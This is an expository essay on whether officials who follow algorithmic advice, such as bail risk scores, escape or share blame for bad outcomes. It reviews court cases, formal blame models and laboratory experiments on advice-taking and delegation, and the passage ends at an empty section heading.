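# Following AI advice as a way of sharing blame for bad outcomes

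## Advice, responsibility and blame: the basic ideas

Judges, doctors, loan officers and caseworkers rarely decide without advice. Nearly all of it used to come from colleagues and experts, but much of it now comes from algorithms. These are computational procedures that use past records to estimate how likely an outcome is, and some also recommend an action. Advice can improve a decision, and it can also give the decision-maker someone or something to blame if the decision turns out badly. Researchers in psychology, economics, law and public administration have studied whether decision-makers want this protection from blame and whether the people who judge them grant it.

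Many of the examples come from bail decisions, which determine whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. On July 4, 2017, San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old on felony probation, for gun possession and parole violations. A week later, Judge Sharon Reardon released him into a program of regular check-ins. According to *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), an NPR story carried by KPBS, she followed the recommendation that came with his Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score computed from nine risk factors such as age, charges and criminal history. Five days after his release, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, 71, on Twin Peaks, and Decuir shot and killed him. A jury convicted both of first-degree murder. They were sentenced to life without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's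 *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

French's family blamed the judge, Reardon. His partner wanted her "held accountable", and his sister said she was as responsible for his death as the people who murdered him. Eric Siddall, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, which did not use the tool, blamed the algorithm's influence on judges, because he thought they found it hard to go against something "couched in science". A New Jersey bail bondsman, whose business the tool threatened, compared it to a Magic 8-ball. Nancy Rubin, who ran the non-profit that operated the tool for the sheriff, said her own staff had apparently miscounted the days Mims had spent in jail. *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* reports the district attorney's account that the staff had failed to enter Mims's earlier jail term, and that the tool would have recommended holding him if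 they had entered it.

Suppose the staff had entered it and Reardon had released Mims anyway. Her decision and French's death would have been the same, but she would have overridden the tool instead of following it. French's sister could hardly have blamed her more. Researchers can test whether the public, a jury or an electorate would have, but they first need to separate several ideas that people treat as one in everyday speech.

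### Responsibility, blame and liability

A person is responsible for an outcome if she had a part in it. She bears blame if others fault her for it, and she is liable if the law makes her answer for it. Reardon, Rubin's staff and the foundation that created the PSA all had some part in the release of Mims. People differed over how much to blame each of them. The only people convicted over French's death were the two who robbed and shot him.

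American judges are generally immune from damages suits over their rulings, so a judge can bear much blame without any liability. The maker of a tool can escape liability too. In New Jersey, June Rodgers sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which was responsible for the PSA, after her son's murder, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released days earlier. The trial court dismissed her claim because the PSA is not a "product" under the state's product liability law, and the appeal court agreed, according to the text of its opinion in FindLaw's *Rodgers v. Christie*. In a passage quoted in a legal blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *An Algorithm for Predicting Recidivism Isn't a Product for Products Liability Purposes*, the appeal court reasoned that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise free-speech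 problems. According to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), an account from the sued foundation's successor, the trial judge had also held that the PSA "merely informs" the judge's decision, so in law the decision stayed with the court.

Blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. An observer can hold the algorithm, the clerk who mistyped the data and the judge who trusted them each fully to blame. The phrase "sharing blame" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a fixed amount to be divided. A study that measures only whether people blame the algorithm cannot show that they blame the official who used it any less.

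Following advice can itself attract blame. Following means deciding as the advice recommends, and overriding means deciding against it. Deference is narrower, and means following advice against one's own judgment or without having formed one. A judge who reads the file, concludes that the defendant is safe to release, and then releases the defendant as an AI tool recommends has followed the advice without deferring to it. Observers who accuse an office-holder of abdication think that person owed them a judgment and gave it up. Because outsiders seldom know how a judge reached a decision, they may see abdication where the judge only agreed with the advice.

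### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, and a recommendation is advice about what to do. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) treats the step from one to the other as a value judgment, because many different recommendations fit the same prediction. If a defendant has a 15 percent chance of missing court or being rearrested, a county that recommends release for everyone below 20 percent will recommend releasing him, and a county with a 10 percent cutoff will recommend holding him. The two counties can use the same tool and data but disagree about how much risk is worth accepting to keep people out of jail.

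Albright sorts decision systems by how far they rely on algorithms. At one end the human gets no algorithmic information, and at the other a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome. In between, the human decides, either with a prediction alone or with a prediction and a recommendation. San Francisco's system provided both. One algorithm scored Mims's risk, and another turned the score into a recommendation that he could safely be released.

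The distinction between a recommendation and a bare prediction matters for blame because someone other than the judge, such as a legislature, a court administration or a company, chose the recommendation's cut-off. A judge who releases a defendant below it can say that the policy was not hers. A bare prediction protects her less, since she still had to decide what a 15 percent risk called for. Albright describes a recommendation as lowering a judge's "liability", an idea she tests on Kentucky bail records. By this she means blame that damages the judge's reputation, not legal exposure.

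### How researchers measure the use of advice

In the commonest laboratory method, the judge-advisor system, the "judge" is simply whoever has to make an estimate. She gives a first answer, sees an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a final answer. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) sets out the usual measure, called weight of advice or weight on advice:

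weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates a defendant's chance of missing court at 20 percent. An algorithm estimates 60 percent, and she revises her estimate to 30. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the advice, so her weight on advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway toward it, and 1 that she adopted it fully. If her first estimate matches the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

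The method works only for numerical judgments. A judge who must either hold or release a defendant cannot move a quarter of the way towards release, so studies of such choices count how often people choose what the advice recommended, or how often they switch to it after seeing it. These counts are cruder, and without a record of what the person would have done alone, researchers cannot use them to tell deference from agreement.

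Weight on advice also doesn't show why people changed their judgments. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) attributed advice-taking to a mixture of reluctance to reject help, a wish to improve one's judgment, and a wish to share responsibility. They inferred the last motive from experienced participants taking more advice when more was at stake. But people who care more about getting important answers right would also take more advice on them, even if they weren't thinking about blame.

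People may follow advice because it is probably right or because following it saves effort, and neither reason has to do with blame. An official who follows a tool because it is usually right should follow a good tool more than a poor one, even if nobody will ever learn what she decided. Saving effort should matter most when the caseload is heavy and checking the file takes time. The wish to avoid blame should grow when other people will see the outcome and know who decided, and it can lead an official to follow advice that she thinks is worse than her own view. Siddall argued that judges follow the algorithm for this reason, even when their instinct and the record point the other way, because they do not want to be overturned or to look capricious. To isolate this motive, an experimenter has to keep the quality of the advice and the work involved constant, and change only who will be held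 responsible for the result.

In practice, though, motives overlap. An official who follows a tool because it has a good record can also reasonably cite that record if the tool fails, and observers who accept this defense may simply be judging her fairly.

### Three routes to the same harm

To find out whether advice changes blame, researchers keep the decision and the harm fixed and vary only the advice. In the bail example, the judge always releases the defendant, who then kills someone. In one version, the judge decides alone. In another, the tool recommends release and she follows this wrong advice. In the third, the tool recommends detention and she overrides this correct advice. Researchers usually do this with a vignette experiment, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a short story and rate the person in it. Some studies recruit mock jurors, members of the public who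 judge a hypothetical lawsuit as a jury would.

People call advice "correct" or "wrong" once they know the outcome. If a tool gives a defendant a 5 percent chance of violence and so recommends release, its advice may have been sound even if he then commits a violent act.

Two quantities come out of the comparison:

shielding effect = blame after deciding alone − blame after following wrong advice

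override penalty = blame after overriding correct advice − blame after deciding alone

If both effects are positive, advice reduces blame for those who follow it and increases blame for those who do not. Either effect could also be zero or negative. If the shielding effect were negative, observers would blame a judge who followed the advice more than one who had no tool, as they might if they think following it means giving up responsibility for the decision.

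Some studies leave out the version in which the judge decides alone and compare only the follower with the overrider. When the two quantities are added, blame after deciding alone cancels out, and what remains is the gap between overriding and following. Such a study measures the sum and cannot divide it. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, people give the follower 4 points of blame and the overrider 7. The gap is 3, and it is compatible with very different facts, as these invented figures show:

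| Blame after deciding alone | Shielding effect | Override penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

In the top row, the tool can only help the judge. If she follows it and things go wrong, she gains 3 points of protection, and overriding it brings her no extra blame. In the bottom row, she would have faced less blame if the court had never bought the tool. The sum may be enough to study whether a tool's output steers judges who already have it, since it shows how much more blame a fatal release brings when the tool recommended detention than when it recommended release. To learn whether introducing the tool protects officials, the researcher also needs a comparison with a judge who decided alone.

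Studies that compare an algorithm with a human adviser can show whether the source of the advice matters. But both groups in these studies receive advice, so measuring how much advice shields a judge from blame also requires a comparison with a judge who received none.

Actual cases fit this scheme less neatly. In November 2021 a Milwaukee court commissioner set bail at $1,000 for Darrell Brooks, as the prosecutor had asked. Brooks posted it, and on November 21 he drove through the Christmas parade in Waukesha, killing six people and wounding more than 60, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *There are no excuses*. A pretrial assessment had rated him high risk. In *Milwaukee DA Chisholm statement re Darrell E. Brooks*, the Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office called the bail request "inappropriately low" and conceded that it was inconsistent with that assessment. State legislators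 asked the governor to remove the district attorney, John Chisholm, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *State legislators call on Evers to remove John Chisholm*.

Albright uses the episode as an example of how going against a recommendation can expose an official to more blame. But Chisholm said, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin debates cash bail changes in wake of Waukesha parade tragedy* (2022), that nobody had uploaded the assessment to the case management system and that the prosecutor had an overwhelming caseload. If so, the prosecutor did not override the warning but never read it, though this did little to spare Chisholm from blame.

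### Visible and invisible errors

French's death and the Waukesha killings were visible errors, mistakes that others could see afterwards. Bail also produces invisible errors. In August 2018 Judge Megan Thornton of Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have turned up for court and stayed out of trouble if Thornton had let him go, so if jailing him was a mistake, nobody can see it.

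The same asymmetry arises wherever the cautious choice prevents anyone from seeing how the riskier one would have turned out. A bank sees which loans go unpaid, but not the repayments that rejected applicants would have made. Researchers can estimate how many detained defendants would have behaved well if released, but a newspaper cannot tell from an estimate which defendants those were. A person who worries only about blame therefore has a reason to be harsh, even when no algorithm is involved.

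The two effects also depend on whether a mistake can come to light. If Reardon had overridden the tool's recommendation and kept Mims in jail, French would probably have lived, but nobody would have known to thank Reardon. If Mims had been harmless, nobody would have known to blame her for detaining him. A judge who detains against advice to release therefore runs little risk of an override penalty. The penalty threatens a judge who releases against advice to detain, because any crime that follows can be compared with the tool's recorded advice. Shielding also matters mainly to judges who release, because judges seldom have to defend a needless detention.

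## Models of why fear of blame would lead officials to defer

The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score, after which the defendant commits a crime. Critics can then cite the score in the court record and ask why she ignored it. Surden thinks she would be safer adopting the tool's recommendation, because "she can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification". This troubles him partly because the number looks more exact than it is. He also thinks accountability shifts from the judge to the system, and from the government to the company that owns the algorithm.

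Surden claims that overriding the tool brings officials extra blame (the override penalty) and that following it protects them from blame (the shielding effect). His example illustrates the override penalty better, because a judge who adopts a high score jails the defendant and seldom has to defend that decision.

Doctors face a legal version of this pressure. A doctor is liable for malpractice if her care fell below the profession's standard and harmed the patient. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), argue that once machine-learning systems diagnose demonstrably better than doctors, malpractice law will make using them part of that standard. A doctor who overrides the machine would then take "a terrible malpractice risk". Their claim applies only where the machine alone is significantly more likely to be right than the doctor, and in those cases deferring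 usually serves the patient.

Froomkin and colleagues fear a harm that builds up over years. If doctors stop contradicting the machine, medical databases fill with diagnoses and treatments that the machine chose. When it consistently misreads some set of symptoms, nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake, and fewer specialists remain to notice it. Froomkin and colleagues would rewrite the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. Participation alone would not make it safer for a doctor to disagree with the machine, and they accept that the law would need further rules for doctors who override it.

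Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians try harder to escape blame for unpopular actions than to win credit for popular ones. They look for scapegoats, shift responsibility to others, and even give up discretion that would have let them claim credit. Weaver later applied this reasoning to the spread of automatic inflation adjustments in American federal programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Legislators gave up the chance to take credit for popular increases and let a formula set them.

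Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) use the distinction between "blame makers" and "blame takers" from Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game*, and they separate avoiding blame before it arises from reacting to it afterwards. Advice could help a blame taker at both stages, since she can follow it beforehand and cite it afterwards. But she keeps more of the decision than Weaver's legislators did. Once a formula adjusts benefits, nobody has to vote on them, whereas a judge with a risk score still sets bail. If the outcome is bad, she can blame the tool, but the legislature that adopted it can respond that she had discretion over the decision.

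### A bail judge's costs

Albright models the argument with a judge who chooses between harsh bail, which requires money or keeps the defendant in jail, and lenient bail, which requires no money. The judge weighs only the damage each choice could do to her reputation.

If she sets harsh bail, the defendant may stay in jail, and this has a cost for her. If he gets out and then misses court or is arrested again, she pays nothing, because events have made her strictness look right. If she sets lenient bail he goes free, and any misconduct makes her look wrong. Detention costs her something even though nobody can show that it was needless, because nobody can show that it was justified either. Her expected costs are:

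harsh bail = chance of detention × cost of a detention

lenient bail = chance of misconduct × cost of a visible error

Suppose a defendant has a 0.2 chance of misconduct if released and a 0.5 chance of staying in jail if the judge asks for money. Let a detention cost her 4 points and a visible error 12. Harsh bail then costs 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and lenient bail costs 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so she is harsh. Albright writes the same comparison as a threshold rule, under which the judge sets harsh bail when

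cost of a detention ÷ cost of a visible error < chance of misconduct ÷ chance of detention

Here the left side is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, and the right side is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. With these costs, she is lenient only towards defendants whose chance of misconduct is below about 17 percent.

In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending lenient bail for defendants whose risk level was low or moderate. Judges could already learn the risk level before then, so Albright can compare two theories of why a recommendation matters. In the first, it matters only because it informs. A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk still puts his chance of misconduct at 0.2, so she remains harsh. In the second, a recommendation reduces the penalty for a visible error, because the judge can say that she did what the state advised. If the penalty falls from 12 to 8, the expected penalty for lenient bail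 is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and she switches. Her cut-off rises from 17 to 25 percent, so she no longer requires money bail from defendants whose risk falls between those two figures.

Both theories predict no change for high-risk defendants, for whom Kentucky made no recommendation. For other defendants, one theory predicts no change, while the theory that recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for errors predicts more leniency. Albright estimates that lenient decisions rose by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which fits the second theory.

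That result doesn't establish that the cost is blame. A judge might think that the legislature was entitled to decide how much risk the public should accept, and release more people for that reason. That belief would lower the cost of leniency for her, just as reduced blame would. In an undated abstract of the study on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", while the 2025 version refers to reduced liability.

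To support the blame interpretation, Albright cites New York judges who told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law required it. But a legal requirement is a better excuse than advice a judge could have refused. Albright also cites a school therapist who doubted that anyone could let a student go after a system had rated the student high risk. He was worried about the penalty for overriding a warning. The Kentucky case provides no evidence of that penalty because the state never recommended harsh bail, but the model can include it. If a recommendation to detain raised the judge's loss for a visible error from 12 to 16, her expected loss from lenient bail would be 3.2, and she would release only defendants with less than a 12.5 percent chance of misconduct.

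### When deferring costs less blame than overriding

The same reasoning gives a rule for any official with an adviser. Suppose she has two options, one right and one harmful, and the advice recommends one of them. Let p be her own probability, after looking at the case and the advice, that the advice is wrong. F is the blame she would receive for harm after following it, and O is the blame for harm after overriding it. Her expected blame is:

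following = p × F

overriding = (1 − p) × O

Following costs her less blame when

p < O ÷ (O + F)

If O and F are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and an official who cares only about blame picks whichever option she thinks is more likely to be right. If O is 3 and F is 2, the threshold is 0.6. An official who thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the advice is wrong then expects 1.1 points of blame from following it and 1.35 from overriding it. She therefore defers, even though she thinks the advice is probably wrong.

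In the earlier table of invented blame ratings, the follower always received 4 points and the overrider 7, so all three rows give the same threshold, 7 ÷ 11, or about 64 percent. An official who already has the tool therefore has the same reason to defer whether it protects her or only exposes her to an override penalty. The threshold can't be calculated from the 3-point gap alone. Blame of 1 for following and 4 for overriding has the same gap but gives a threshold of 80 percent, while 7 and 10 gives 59 percent. Anyone estimating the threshold, for instance by using mock jurors' ratings for O and F, needs both levels of blame, measured on a scale where zero means no blame and 4 is twice as bad as 2.

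The rule also assumes that officials receive blame after harm but never credit for success. This is a reasonable simplification for elected officials, since voters in Weaver's account notice losses more than gains. Credit would weaken the pull towards deference. If observers gave an official 1 point for preventing harm by overriding wrong advice, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.6 to 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, and she would have no reason to go against her own judgment. She rarely gets that credit, because a harm that never happened is hard to see. Caring about the harm itself would also weaken the pull. If either error added 5 points of guilt, the threshold would be 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53.

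In bail decisions, almost nobody finds out when a judge jails someone harmless, so the model's prediction depends heavily on what the tool recommends. If the tool recommends detention and the judge follows wrong advice, she makes this hidden error, and F might be 0.1. If she overrides correct advice, the defendant commits a crime, and O might be 3. She then detains unless she is about 97 percent sure that the tool is wrong. If the tool recommends release, she makes the hidden error by overriding correct advice. With O at 0.1 and F at 2, she follows the advice only if she thinks there is less than a 5 percent chance that it is wrong.

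Fear of blame therefore makes this judge defer to warnings and resist reassurance. A recommendation to release would have to shield her from much of the blame to change her decision, and even cutting F from 2 to 0.5 would raise her threshold only to 17 percent. Some evidence from elections fits the prediction about warnings. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants.

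### Recommendations that change what people want to avoid

In Albright's model, the judge loses less from a mistake that the recommendation supports. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) instead adds a loss for mistakes that the recommendation warned against. A designer chooses when the tool recommends a safe or a risky action, and a decision-maker sees the recommendation and also knows things that the tool doesn't. Both dislike needless caution and harm, but the decision-maker also suffers the additional loss if she goes against the advice and is wrong.

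Suppose jailing a harmless defendant is a loss of 1, releasing one who then offends is a loss of 3, and the judge loses another 2 if she released him against the tool's advice. Without the extra loss, she should release anyone whose chance of offending is 25 percent or less. After a recommendation to jail, she releases only those at one-sixth (about 17 percent) or less, so she overrides the recommendation only when she is at least five-sixths sure that it is wrong. This threshold follows from the rule in the previous section, with F equal to 1 and O equal to 5. If she puts a defendant's chance at 20 percent, having already taken the tool's advice into account, the designer would want him released, because the expected loss is 0.6 from release and 0.8 from jail. The judge's own expected loss from release is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so she jails him.

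The designer loses when the judge has noticed something about the defendant that the tool could not measure, but the threat of an extra penalty stops her from acting on it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the designer's expected losses never fall as the penalty grows, and that advice can leave decisions worse than no advice at all. This happens, for instance, if the penalty is very large and the tool has much less information than the judge, who then follows its poor advice closely although she would have decided well alone. The penalty matters most in hard cases, where she is likely to err whatever she does, because whether she agrees with the tool may then be the main difference between her options.

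McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the tool. If judges find it hard to override recommendations to jail, the designer should issue fewer of them, at least when the extra penalty for overriding is small. The designer can also let the tool answer "don't know". McLaughlin and Spiess show that a well-designed tool with this third answer leads to decisions at least as good as those of the person alone or the machine alone. This holds only if the neutral answer brings no penalty. If the public took a missing recommendation as a sign of danger, the judge would again face an extra penalty for releasing a defendant who went on to do harm.

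McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the extra loss. The first is that bad outcomes trigger audits, malpractice suits and awkward questions for a hiring manager, and these are worse for someone who ignored a recommendation. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A person who treats the recommended action as her starting point will feel a mistake against it as a loss, even if no one else learns of it. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, this alone would double the weight of an error made against the advice. Regret and fear of blame produce the same choices in the model, so observing that officials defer cannot show which one is the cause.

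Whether deference does harm also depends on how good the official's judgment is. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Fear of blame would have improved those judges' decisions if it had stopped them from overriding, but it might have kept the other 10 percent from using what they knew. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge a related exception. If the judge and the designer disagree from the start about how bad each error is, a reluctance to override can bring the judge's decisions closer to what the designer wants.

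### Observers who punish abdication

Surden's argument requires observers to accept the tool as an excuse, but they may instead see following it as abdicating responsibility. Following advice could then both reduce and increase blame. Suppose a judge who decided alone would receive 3 points of blame for a fatal release. Following the advice takes off 1 point, because she had some basis for her decision, and adds 2 for abdication. She ends up with 4 points, so the shielding effect is −1.

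The political scientist Eri Bertsou found that the public wants experts involved mainly in how governments carry out decisions, and less in which decisions they make. If people see an algorithm as one more expert, they may resent a judge who lets it choose between jail and release. Pointing to the algorithm afterwards could increase that resentment. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during crises kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. These experiments were about what executives say in a crisis, so they bear only indirectly on a judge who followed a score. Survey experiments have since tested the abdication theory directly.

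Even if the theory is true, officials may still defer. An official who already has a tool only compares the blame for following it (F) with the blame for overriding it (O). If abdication raises F from 3 to 4 and O is 7, she still defers until she thinks there is a 64 percent chance that the advice is wrong. The theory would give her a reason to oppose buying the tool, or to avoid looking at its output if she could. She overrides advice that she thinks is probably right only if F exceeds O. With F at 5 and O at 3, the threshold is 37.5 percent, so she rejects advice that she thinks is 60 percent likely to be right.

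How much blame O gets may also depend on who is judging her. People who distrust experts may think overriding one is reasonable and blame her less for it, while people who trust experts may see the same decision as reckless. An official who fears blame from both groups can follow the tool and write down her own reasons for agreeing with it, whether or not she had any beforehand.

### A formal rule for dividing responsibility

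Observers need not be consistent in how they blame people, but computer scientists have tried to write rules that would divide responsibility consistently. Some earlier ones used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a joint result according to what each participant contributed. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that this can assign more blame to participants for doing more of the work. They begin by comparing the chosen way of making decisions with an alternative:

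blameworthiness = chance of harm under the chosen policy − chance of harm under the alternative

A negative result counts as zero, and the rule discounts a positive one if the chosen policy is cheaper. Suppose a hospital's staff make the wrong decision in 10 percent of cases on their own and in 12 percent with an AI system. The blameworthiness of introducing the system is then 2 percentage points, minus any discount. If the error rate with the system were 8 percent, the blameworthiness would be zero.

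Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility for particular harms in a system that decides cases itself when its prediction is confident and passes doubtful ones to a person. If a person deciding alone would have avoided the harm, the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on are responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake, she is responsible when the AI passed her the case. When it did not, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though involving her would have changed nothing, because the rule expects them always to consider whether a human could help.

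This rule does not protect a person who receives a doubtful case, makes her own mistake and can show that the AI agreed with her. It also does not clearly cover someone misled by bad advice. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin define an avoidable harm as one that asking a human would have prevented, which leaves out the judge who would have detained a defendant if the tool had not told her to release him.

Their measure of blameworthiness still applies to an official choosing between two options. Following the advice leads to harm with probability p, and overriding it leads to harm with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.55, following has a blameworthiness of 0.10 and overriding has none. For any p, she avoids all blameworthiness by choosing the option that is more likely to be right. Observers who judged her this way would therefore give her no reason to defer against her own judgment. But to judge her this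 way, they would need to know how likely the advice was to be wrong when she decided. A grieving family or a newspaper usually knows only what happened afterwards and what the tool recommended.

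## Experiments on people who take advice: do they want to share responsibility?

All these models assume that officials expect blame and try to reduce it. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption, though only on ordinary people, because the experimenter controls how much is at stake, who gives the advice and who can punish people for the result.

Harvey and Fischer trained participants at a low, medium or high level on a task in which some judgments were more important than others. In a later test session, participants could see advice but no longer got feedback. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices. Everyone took more advice from advisers with more experience than their own, and how much they took depended on the gap, but someone who only wanted to be accurate would do the same. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important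 judgments, which is the evidence that they wanted to share responsibility.

A wish to be accurate could explain the doubling, even though a judgment's importance doesn't change who is likely to be right. An adviser's estimate that deserves a weight of 0.4 on an important judgment deserves the same weight on a trivial one. But using advice well takes attention, and on a trivial judgment a participant may barely move from her first answer. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.2 when little depends on the answer and 0.4 when a lot does, she has doubled her use of advice just because she was more attentive.

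Harvey and Fischer thought experience had taught people to tell important judgments from unimportant ones. That doesn't favor either explanation, because people need to know which judgments matter whether they are taking more care over them or worrying about answering for them. A better test would let people shed responsibility without making a good result more likely.

### Handing over the choice

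Delegating a decision goes further than taking advice, because someone else makes the final choice. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham ran experiments in which people could delegate decisions about business, hotels and meals. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports that participants were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves. This suggests that they were concerned about responsibility, since a person who books herself a bad hotel has nobody else to answer to.

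Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham also found that people delegated only to someone who could take on the responsibility, whether or not that person was an expert. People choosing for others were no more willing than people choosing for themselves to flip a coin or put off the decision, which would have spared them the choice without making anyone else responsible. Neither result fits the idea that people delegate only to get a better decision.

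*Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, describes eight experiments on consumers that separate two things people might want to avoid, disappointment with a poor outcome and regret about their own decision. Both contributed to the decision to delegate, but only anticipated regret led to it directly. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, regret can lead to the same choice as fear of blame, so delegating doesn't show that people worry about what others will think.

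Steffel and Williams also found that people delegated difficult decisions regardless of how important they were. If people want to avoid responsibility even for unimportant choices, then taking more advice on important judgments is weak evidence of that wish. Delegating a purchase is different from adjusting an estimate, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. But the result gives some support to the view that the experienced participants in the 1997 experiment were being careful.

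### Whether a machine can share responsibility

If people delegate only to someone who can take on responsibility, a machine may be no more useful to them than a coin flip. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked 85 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine buying a phone. In the story, the customer goes to the shop wanting one model, follows a suggestion to buy another at the same price, and later realizes the original choice would have been better. Some participants read that the suggestion came from a clerk, and others that it came from an algorithm-based website.

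Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the choice on a ten-point scale. The average was 8.4 after the clerk's suggestion and 6.6 after the algorithm's. When they considered the same choice again, this time a year later, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4.

This is weak evidence. Only the second difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04, against 0.09 for the first), and Beretta and colleagues found no difference in regret, disappointment or guilt. They discarded more than half of their participants, 26 of them for contradictory answers, and kept 38. No participants imagined choosing without advice, so we can't tell from the ratings how much responsibility either adviser removed. Beretta and colleagues also wonder whether participants suspected the clerk of hidden intentions. A customer who trusted such a clerk might blame herself for being gullible,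 which would make the algorithm look better by comparison.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, predicted the opposite: people should find it harder to share responsibility with a computer than with a person, because a computer has no free will or emotions and can't consider consequences as a person does. Their 399 participants in Jena, Germany, mostly students, played a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. A dictator who decided alone could take 5 points and give the recipient 5, or take 6 and give the recipient 1. In another version, two dictators decided together, and the unequal split went through only if both chose it. In a further version, a computer replaced one of the two dictators. Participants knew that it chose the unequal split as often as human players had.

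Before learning the outcome, the dictators rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner gave ratings 14 points lower on average than those who decided alone. Ratings with a computer partner were about 2 points lower still, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having a computer partner therefore reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as having a human one.

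Some of that relief was justified. A dictator whose partner can block the unequal split has less control over it than one who decides alone, and a lower rating may just reflect this. Sharing the decision didn't clearly change anything else. Dictators felt about as guilty in every version, and although those with partners chose the unequal split somewhat more often, the differences could have been due to chance. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected a larger effect because Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had found that 26 percent of dictators chose the selfish option when deciding alone and 65 percent did when two had to agree.

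*Sharing responsibility with a machine*, a 2017 conference paper by Strobel and Kirchkamp, reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in its abstract, but the abstract of the 2018 version reported none. The two abstracts may refer to different comparisons, because the 2018 results show a large difference between deciding alone and deciding with another person, but almost none between human and computer partners.

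The phone experiment and the dictator game had conflicting results on whether a machine takes away more responsibility than a person does, but they also gave people different reasons to trust the machine. A customer might expect an algorithm to know more about phones than a clerk, and feel that following it was sensible. Kirchkamp and Strobel removed this reason by making the computer act exactly as people had. They also had much more data than Beretta and colleagues, with about 60 dictators in each version. Their result is the better guide to how a machine affects people's sense of responsibility when it is no more reliable than a person.

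People may feel less responsible after using a machine without having turned to it for that purpose. In *Blame the Machine*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) looked for this motive in people's choices. They asked 288 people, mostly German students and young professionals, to imagine being an executive at a large company and to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some participants read that the company would use their predictions to choose whom to promote, and others read that it would choose whom to dismiss. All could leave the predictions to an algorithm. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should hand over the predictions more readily when dismissals depend on them than when promotions do.

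Participants predicting for dismissals were only slightly more likely to use the algorithm (38 of 152, or 25 percent) than those predicting for promotions (28 of 136, or 21 percent), and the gap could easily be chance. Practice with the algorithm mattered more. Among people who first saw it make ten predictions alongside the employees' real scores, 15 percent handed over the task, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. Seeing it make mistakes seems to have put people off using it, even though its errors were no larger on average than their own.

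This doesn't rule out a blame motive. The data are uncertain enough that the odds of handing over a dismissal could be anywhere from about 30 percent lower than the odds of handing over a promotion to more than twice as high. There was also little blame to escape, because the employees were imaginary and participants only predicted their scores, while the company applied a cut-off that participants didn't know. Steffel and her co-authors let people hand a choice that affected someone else to another person. Maasland and Weißmüller offered only an algorithm, so their results can't show whether people doubted that it could take the blame or had no blame to give it.

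Confidence in the algorithm predicted its use better than the type of decision did. Each additional point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of using it. But Maasland and Weißmüller asked about confidence after people had chosen, so some participants may have been justifying their choice.

### Delegating when others can punish

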